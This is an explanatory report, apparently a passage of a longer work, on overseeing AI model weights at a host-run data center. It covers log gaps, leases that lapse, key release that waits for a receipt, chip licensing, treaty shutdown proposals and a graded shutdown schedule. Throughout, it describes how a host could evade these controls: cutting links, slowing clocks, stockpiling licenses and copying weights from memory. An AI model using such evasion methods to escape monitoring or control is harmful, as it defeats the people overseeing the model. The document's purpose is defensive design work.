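A supervisor can borrow the check of how well the line was working just before a gap, but the rest of the method is harder to transfer. Welch and colleagues had thousands of vessels and a labeled set of deliberate gaps, while nobody has a set of known data center thefts to test a rule on. They also had to discard all gaps shorter than 12 hours, and a thief at the invented site would need far less time than that.

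### The EU rule for a broken tracking device

Governments run their own tracking systems besides AIS. A European Union regulation requires fishing vessels to carry a working device that automatically sends their position to the authorities. According to Ireland's fisheries regulator, the SFPA, new rules on what happens when the device fails took effect on 10 January 2026 and replaced most of a 2011 regulation.

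The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025) covers failures of the device that reports a fishing vessel's position. Once the vessel's master learns of a failure, he must send the position by other means at least every four hours. If he does not, he must send it immediately or return to port. After a failure, the vessel may not leave port again until the authorities of its flag state (the country that registered it) confirm that the device works. They can make an exception to let the vessel sail for a repair or, in rare cases, because the repair is taking too long.

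The authorities must notify the master or the vessel's operator if they receive nothing for 12 consecutive hours or if the manual reports stop. If this happens more than three times in a calendar year, they must have the device thoroughly checked and investigate whether someone tampered with it. They must also store manual reports so that nobody can confuse them with automatic ones, which is sensible because the master could type in any position. For vessels under 12 meters, being outside network coverage does not count as a failure.

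The master has to justify a failure to report while the device is broken, but not the breakage itself. This avoids most arguments about the cause, because the authorities can keep the vessel in port without first proving that he sabotaged the device. An honest master can comply simply by continuing to report.

A host could have the same duty to use a fallback, such as satellite heartbeats when the fiber fails, though the intervals would have to be much shorter than four hours. The limit on repeated failures would also work well for data centers. Suppose an agreement required an inspection whenever four or more months in a year had a long gap. Even on the bad link from the earlier example, where an honest host has a long gap in 5 percent of months, this rule would trigger an inspection about once in 450 years. If a host staged outages in 30 percent of months, the rule would trigger one about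 every other year.

The ban on leaving port is harder to apply to data centers. A vessel in port cannot fish, but a data center with a broken link can keep running the model, and a thief inside can keep copying it.

### Adverse inference in US courts

Once evidence is missing, a court can draw an *adverse inference*, which is the conclusion that evidence a party lost or withheld would have hurt that party's case. In US civil trials, the judge may draw this inference or instruct a jury that it may do so.

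Before December 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about how much fault this required. Several, including the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, had held that negligence could be enough, according to *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. The revised Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure changed the standard for lost electronic information, such as a badge database, but not for lost physical evidence, such as a paper visitors' book.

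Suppose the developer of the model at the invented site sues the host in a US federal court over a suspected theft. As in the earlier example, 50 records are missing, and the host supplies 44 and blames a bad disk for the other six. The judge would follow several steps set out in the text of the rule and the official committee note, both reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*.

The judge asks whether the host had a duty to preserve the six records for the lawsuit. That duty begins when a party can reasonably foresee litigation. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the rule itself does not create this duty. A clause requiring the host to keep records for a year would not settle the question, because the committee warned that a separate obligation to keep information is not necessarily a duty to keep it for a particular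 lawsuit.

The court next considers whether the host took reasonable steps to preserve the records. If it did, the rule does not apply. The committee gave a flooded computer room and a failed cloud service as examples of losses outside a party's control, but courts may also ask how far the party knew of such risks and protected against them. A court might find that a host in a war zone did not take reasonable steps if it kept both copies in one building.

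If the host did not take reasonable steps, the judge considers whether the developer can get the information elsewhere, for example from the storage system's own reports. If the developer can, the judge imposes no sanctions for the loss. In *Hubbard v. Crow*, a dispute over an unedited podcast recording, the court refused sanctions because Crow had not shown that the material could not be recovered, according to National Law Review's *Rethinking Discovery Obligations for Modern Digital Files* (2025).

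If the records are permanently lost, the judge's options depend on the host's intent. If the host was careless and the loss harmed the developer's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss or excluding host evidence that the lost records could have contradicted. The judge must find that the host intended to deprive the developer of the records before presuming that they were unfavorable to the host, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, or deciding the case against the host. Allman (2024) describes this as a requirement of "specific intent".

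The committee reasoned that negligence "does not logically support" the inference, because a careless party loses helpful and harmful evidence alike. A purely careless loss therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This argument is convincing when someone forgets to turn off automatic deletion, but less so when a host deliberately bought cheap disks because it preferred not to have the records. A judge could treat that as intent, but someone would have to prove it, and a decision not to buy backups looks much the same whether the host wanted to save money or conceal something.

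Rule 37(e) also covers only information that a party has lost. If the host still has the six records and refuses to produce them, courts can use the older instructions on missing evidence, which do not depend on that rule. Which rules apply may therefore depend on whether the disk still works.

The committee did not assign the burden of proving prejudice to either side. It observed that a party may find it unfair to have to prove what was in data it never had. A supervisor has the same difficulty but, unlike a court, cannot make the host's engineers testify under oath or have an expert examine the disk. A court also has months to decide, and it needs a high standard of proof because one side may lose the case as a result. The supervisor has to decide within minutes whether to cut off access, and that precaution needs less proof than an accusation of theft.

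### Burden of proof, time for repair and breach

| | Who must show what | Time for repair | Is the gap itself a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards in Iran | Iran must account for its material, but the IAEA does not infer diversion from silence | No fixed limit for access after the strikes, but "long overdue" within a year | According to the IAEA, the missing report and refused access are; Iran disputes this |
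| Test-ban stations in Russia | Nobody had to prove anything | Bilibino was back within a week | No, only grounds for inquiry |
| EU fishing vessels | The master must keep reporting, and the authorities must investigate tampering | Manual reports every four hours, and no new voyage until the device works | Not the failure of the device, but failing to report by other means |
| US federal courts | The side seeking the harshest sanctions usually has to establish intent | As long as the court allows for finding a replacement | Only if the party had a duty to preserve the data and did not take reasonable steps |

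The IAEA and the EU both treat the duty to report as separate from any suspicion of worse conduct, and an agreement with a host could do the same. Suppose the host must send heartbeats by satellite within five minutes of a fiber failure and deliver every missing record from the retained copy within seven days. If record 304,950 has not arrived by the eighth day, the host is in breach, and the supervisor can demand an inspection or suspend chip deliveries without claiming that anyone stole the weights. An accusation of theft would need further evidence, such as the storage system's report of a transfer.

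The agreement should also list the excuses it accepts, such as an attack on the building, and what the host must provide instead of the missing records. Iran's case shows why both are needed. Inspectors there had a rule requiring a special report after an attack, but no alternative when Iran considered the report itself dangerous. An agreement could allow the host to give sensitive details to a third country that both sides trust. It should also state what the supervisor may conclude from a record that never arrives, because a court applying Rule 37(e) might not draw that conclusion on its own.

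The wording of an agreement cannot give the supervisor the power that a flag state has over a fishing boat. The EU rule works partly because the authorities license the vessel and control the port it must return to. A host backed by its own government is more like Iran or Russia. It can accept that it is in breach and still refuse access, leaving the supervisor with only diplomacy and trade pressure, unless the servers stop automatically when the records do.

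## Dead-man signals and access that waits for a receipt

For servers to stop when the records stop, something inside the building must react to the silence. A *dead-man signal* is a regular signal whose absence sets off an alarm or a shutdown, like the pedal that a train driver must keep pressed. The invented site's heartbeats already serve as one, because the collector sounds an alarm when three in a row don't arrive. The supervisor still has to decide what the alarm should trigger.

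The mildest response is to alert staff on duty, who call the host, try the satellite path and ask the carrier about faults. Meanwhile, the host can still do everything it could before, including loading more copies of the weights and copying them to another machine. If nobody at the site acts within about ten minutes of the alarm, a thief can finish copying the weights.

A *lease* is permission to operate that expires unless the supervisor renews it. During a silence, the host can still run and copy the model, but only until the lease expires. The servers then stop without anyone having to reach them.

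The supervisor can also block servers from loading the weights until the collector sends a receipt confirming that it holds the record of the request. The host then can't load a new copy while the collector is receiving nothing. Servers that loaded the weights earlier keep running, though, and someone might still copy the weights out of their memory.

### How a lease works

A workstation that keeps its own copy of a shared file has to check whether the original has changed, and asking the file server every time is slow. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced a way to avoid these repeated checks. The server grants the workstation a lease, a period of, say, ten seconds during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows any waiting change.

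The server therefore doesn't need to distinguish a dead workstation from a disconnected one. This is useful to a supervisor, whose collector can't reliably distinguish a dead source from a delayed one. Once the supervisor stops renewing the lease, it knows the time by which the site will stop, even if no messages can get through.

At the invented site, the lease could be a short signed message that names the server and states how long it may run. The collector sends a new lease every minute if it has every record due by then. If the lease runs out, the approved software on the server erases the weights from memory.

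Part of each lease is lost on the way. In Gray and Cheriton's model, the holder can use

term granted − delivery time − allowance for clock error.

Their allowance covers only clocks that drift by accident. A host that could slow a server's clock to half speed would turn a two-hour lease into a four-hour one, so the server has to measure the lease with an internal counter that the host can't adjust. The software that erases the weights also has to run on hardware the host can't open, because a host that can read the server's memory can ignore the lease.

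### How long a lease should last

Suppose the site has twelve outages a year, lasting two hours on average, and that their lengths follow an *exponential distribution*, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *L* hours is then e^(−L/2), where e is about 2.718. A lease of *L* hours stops the site

12 × e^(−L/2)

times a year.

| Lease | Stops per year | Average time stopped per year | Longest unobserved running | One-terabyte copies possible in that time |
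|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11 | 22 hours | 10 minutes | None complete |
| 2 hours | 4.4 | 8.8 hours | 2 hours | 9 |
| 8 hours | 0.22, or about once in five years | 26 minutes | 8 hours | 36 |
| 24 hours | Practically never | Practically none | 24 hours | 108 |

Lengthening the lease from two hours to eight makes stops twenty times rarer, but it gives the host up to eight unobserved hours whenever the host cuts the link. A ten-minute lease would prevent a complete copy at 10 gigabits per second, but it would stop the site during almost every outage.

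These figures assume that the lease is nearly full when an outage begins. If the site asked for a new eight-hour lease only when the old one ran out, an outage could begin with anywhere from zero to eight hours left, and the site would stop about three times a year. Renewing every minute avoids this and adds almost no overhead. Each new lease has to replace the old one, because a host that could add leases together would soon have weeks in reserve.

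The exponential distribution probably makes long leases look safer than they are. It implies that an outage of more than a day happens about once in 13,600 years, but the drone strikes of 2026 kept data centers in the Gulf offline for months.

A lease can't recall weights that someone has already copied. A copy on other machines needs no renewal, and a host that has one may not care whether the original stops running. A lease is more effective against a host that rents chips to a barred customer, because the customer needs the chips for weeks or months. Leases therefore help the exporting government more than they help the developer.

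### Access that waits for a receipt

To make access wait for a receipt, the supervisor first has the weights encrypted on every disk. When an engineer asks server 14 to load them at 14:07:30, the source creates record 304,950 and sends it to the collector. The collector checks the signature, saves the record to permanent storage and returns a signed receipt containing the record's number and hash. Server 14 gets the decryption key only after the collector returns the receipt.

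If the key is stored at the site, a device there has to check the receipt, and the host could attack that device. The collector can instead keep the key and send it with the receipt, encrypted so that only an attested server can read it. If the host drops the record, the collector never sends the key. Dropping the receipt doesn't help the host either, because the collector already has the record. The host may still be able to extract the key from a server that has received it, so the server should erase both the key and the weights when its lease expires.

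Making access wait for a receipt removes most of the benefit of suppressing record 304,950, because the weights can't be loaded while the link is down. Otherwise, a host could cut the link, load the weights and later blame the outage on a broken router.

The wait for a receipt depends on distance. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes at least 0.2 seconds to cover 20,000 kilometers of cable and come back. Reading a terabyte from storage takes 80 seconds even at 100 gigabits per second, so one such round trip adds only a quarter of a percent to the loading time.

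Waiting for a receipt once per user request would disrupt the service much more. A chatbot that normally starts to answer after 0.5 seconds would take 0.7 seconds, which some users would notice. A program that calls the model 1,000 times in a row, each time building on the previous answer, would take an extra 200 seconds. Waiting for a receipt for every fragment of text would limit each answer to five fragments a second. Users would also get no answers during the link's 24 hours of outages a year.

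Outages affect loading much less. If each of the forty servers loads the weights once a week, about six of the 2,080 loadings a year would fall within an outage and wait two hours on average. However, a power failure can stop every server and the data link at the same time, and all forty servers would then need receipts while none could arrive.

For user requests, the supervisor can allow a limited backlog of unconfirmed records. The site could keep answering while its oldest unconfirmed record is less than 60 seconds old, a backlog of about 20 records at 1,200 records an hour. This limit works like a one-minute lease, so it would also stop the site during nearly every outage. Allowing a longer backlog has the same drawback as a longer lease.

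### What HardLog and OmniLog cost

*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) measured how much a computer slows down when it must secure a record before the event takes effect, though only on a single machine. Its design connects a small audit device to the computer by USB. The computer can't start a program or change its permissions until the device holds all the log entries so far. More frequent events, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and their entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. On average, this slowed programs such as Firefox and the database SQLite by 6.3 percent.

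Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (2023), considered 15 milliseconds too long because a simple attack on their own machine overwrote a known memory address in about five. Before every system call, their system, OmniLog, copies the log entry into memory that the operating system can't reach. It moves the entry to protected storage later. OmniLog slowed programs by an average of 3.2 percent on an Arm processor and 3.6 percent on an x86 processor, the type in most servers. Linux's standard logging tool slowed the same programs by almost 30 percent when it recorded every system call, even though it didn't make them wait for entries to be protected.

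The overhead is low because each entry travels only a short distance. On the x86 machine, copying an entry into protected memory took 1,468 processor cycles, or about half a microsecond at 3 gigahertz. A receipt from another continent takes about 400,000 times as long. The Chromium browser made about 12,000 system calls per second on each core in these tests. If a program had to wait for a distant receipt before each call, it could make about five per second. Both teams ruled out remote storage as too slow.

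HardLog and OmniLog keep their records on or beside the machine they monitor, so they don't replace a collector that the host can't reach. They protect an honest owner from a network intruder. Gandhi and colleagues assume trustworthy administrators, and Ahmad and colleagues exclude physical attacks. At the invented site, however, the host employs the administrators and could unplug the audit device.

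Each server could combine the two, securing ordinary events locally within microseconds and waiting for the distant collector only before loading the weights. This would also shorten the time a host has to delete an entry before the source numbers it, provided the host had not already tampered with the server's software.

Someone then has to decide which events must wait for a receipt, and experience with audit rules suggests they will miss many important ones. Gandhi and colleagues checked seven sets of rules, including government and industry standards, against 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel. The best set recorded only 15.4 percent of an attack's system calls on average. A supervisor who held only the "load weights" command for a receipt might overlook the debugging command that saves a server's memory. Withholding the decryption key until the receipt arrives is safer, because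 nobody can read the encrypted weights without the key.

### What AU-5 requires when logging fails

Ordinary security rules cover systems that can't write their logs. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls for information systems. Control AU-5 requires an organization to alert named people within a set time when logging fails, and then take further actions of its choice. STIGViewer's *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, which reproduces the text, lists overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and stopping the creation of records as examples. According to Open Security Architecture's copy, an organization may also decide to do nothing beyond the alert.

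An enhancement, AU-5(4), calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation after failures that the organization specifies, unless another way of logging is available. The guidance in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* allows an organization to decide that a failure is not severe enough to justify completely shutting down a system that supports its core work.

This flexibility makes sense for a company protecting its own computers, but at a host-run site the host would decide what AU-5 leaves open. It could comply by alerting its own staff and overwriting the oldest records, which might be the ones the supervisor has not yet received. An agreement should therefore fix the response in advance and treat failed delivery to the collector as a failure, even when logging inside the building still works. It should keep the exception for another way of logging,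 because there is less reason to stop anything if heartbeats still arrive by satellite and the source is saving its records on site.

### Licenses that chips check for themselves

A government may want a lease on the chips as well as on the model. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes a version that changes only a chip's *firmware*, the basic software that starts and controls it. A regulator signs a license that allows one particular chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, matches the license to its own identity number, and confirms that it has not used the license before. It then counts down the cycles as it runs, and at zero it stops computing until it gets another license.

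Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is just under eight days of continuous running at 1.5 billion cycles per second. Running the chip more slowly makes the license last longer but doesn't give the host any more computation.

The chip needs no connection to the regulator, so a cable fault doesn't stop it. The owner can request new licenses by email and load them by hand. Without a connection, though, the regulator can't stop a chip at once and can only withhold the next license and wait for the current one to run out. An owner could also save up licenses to use during a dispute, so Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more only after an attestation report shows that the chip has used its earlier ones. A supervisor could also require that the collector hold every record due by then.

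Some chips may only be able to support long licenses. One way to prevent reuse is to burn a fuse in the chip for each license, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, each license would have to last at least 18 days. The alternative is for the chip to generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it, which works like a nonce but makes the system more complicated. In Petrie's basic design, the chip also loses the rest of its license when it powers down, so an honest site with frequent power cuts would need more licenses.

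In 2024, Petrie thought firmware licensing could be ready within a year and that Nvidia's H100 chip, judging by its public documentation, had the necessary security features. He describes the design as a best guess, not a tested product. It is still vulnerable to physical attacks, which he expects to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The design therefore protects better against someone who needs a whole cluster than against a thief who wants to run a stolen model on a few chips. The thief could also use older chips that don't check for a license.

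### Powering off chips that nobody can verify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the strictest proposal. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. If the treaty's technical body decides that current methods don't give sufficient assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the owner must power them off. Inspectors or other approved methods must then continually verify that the chips stay off.

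A shutdown depends on the technical body's judgment, so a broken cable alone would not require one if inspectors in the building could still see what the chips were doing. The draft also allows devices that let the treaty's governing council disable chips remotely. But Scher and colleagues write that current remote monitoring technology probably has security holes that owners could use to bypass it, so they expect to need either permanent on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better technology exists. By that standard, a stream of records from a host-run site would not be enough by itself.

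They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They want to prevent dangerous training runs anywhere, while the supervisor here wants to know who uses one model or one group of chips. A rule that seems proportionate for the first purpose may be excessive for the second.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for international AI agreements and found some form of kill switch in four and firmware licensing in three. It treats shutting down a whole facility as a last resort that remains reliable when other checks fail, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips from one point. But at a host-run site the operator is the host, so the supervisor would need either the host's cooperation or a lease that lapses by itself.

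### The case for and against automatic shutdown

Automatic shutdown keeps a host from gaining by cutting the link that carries its records. If the supervisor can only raise an alarm, the host keeps its customers and income while the two sides argue about what caused the outage. Under a lease, the host loses the service until records arrive again, so it has a strong reason to repair the link and pay for a second one. The shutdown doesn't require proof of sabotage, and neither does the EU rule that keeps a fishing vessel in port until its tracking device works.

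But a site that stops when its records stop is easier to attack. Someone could shut down a model used by hospitals by cutting a cable and jamming a satellite signal, without breaking into a guarded building. An attack on the collector, an expired certificate, or a mistake by the developer's engineers could stop every site that depends on the collector. A second collector in another country reduces this risk if a renewal from either one is enough.

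The host state's more basic objection is that whoever renews the lease can also refuse to, and a foreign government might refuse over a trade dispute unrelated to the records. A ministry that relied on the model would have to plan for that possibility even if it never happened. A switch in Washington would be even harder to reconcile with the Emirati wish for sovereign decision-making than a collector there would be. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only technical feasibility, not such conflicts over sovereignty.

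Petrie suggests that several regulators could share the power to sign, mainly to protect against a stolen key. This could also solve part of the sovereignty problem. If any two of the exporting government, the host state and a third country could renew the lease, the exporting government couldn't shut down the site alone. But the host state and the third country could keep it running over the exporting government's objections, so the arrangement would depend heavily on the choice of third country.

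Requiring a receipt before each loading of the weights is easier to defend than stopping the whole service. The requirement adds a fifth of a second to each load and blocks the act the developer fears most. The host state gives up relatively little, since an outage delays a restart but does not affect servers already running.

### A graded response

A supervisor can combine these measures so that the consequences for the host are minor after a short fault and become severe as the silence lengthens. The table gives one possible schedule for the invented site. It counts silence from the last valid heartbeat on any path and uses the same twelve outages a year.

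| Length of silence | Response | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | No server can load the weights, because no receipt arrives | 12 |
| 3 minutes | The collector alerts staff, who call the host and the carrier | 11.7 |
| 5 minutes | Servers close administrator sessions and only answer users | 11.5 |
| 2 hours | The host must report the cause and admit an inspector within 24 hours | 4.4 |
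| 8 hours | The lease lapses and the servers erase the weights from memory | 0.22 |

The approved software on each server takes the five-minute step on its own, since no instruction can arrive from outside. The step comes well before a copy of the weights at 10 gigabits per second could finish. At 100 gigabits per second it would come too late, so the software should never allow bulk copies of the weights, whatever the state of the link. NIST's catalog has a similar control, which requires the ability to disconnect remote access within a set time that can depend on how critical the system is.

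An inspector's visit can let an honest host avoid a shutdown during a long repair. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready. An inspector who can see the servers and read the retained copy could approve a renewal, which is short enough to send by satellite phone. Getting an inspector to the site within a day is demanding, but the draft treaty similarly suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours from an international airport. If the lease lapses before the inspector arrives, the site must stop and wait for the inspector.

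A second link makes every step after the first few minutes rarer. If one outage in ten affected both the fiber and the satellite link, complete silences would begin 1.2 times a year, and a four-hour lease would stop the site about once in six years. That is slightly less often than with an eight-hour lease and one link, and it gives the host only half as much time unobserved.

For hospitals and other vital services, the host could hold a small reserve of renewals signed in advance, enough for perhaps 72 hours a year. The servers would stay in restricted mode while using it, and the source would record each hour used. A cheating host could use the reserve too, so this deliberately weakens the lease. But no foreign official could shut down a hospital's system overnight, and the host state might then accept the rest of the schedule.

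After a shutdown, the host should have to deliver the missing records from the retained copy before the collector sends any keys. If a fire or an attack has destroyed that copy, an inspection could take its place. Each server then has to pass attestation and wait for its own receipt, so the forty reloads also appear in the collector's records.
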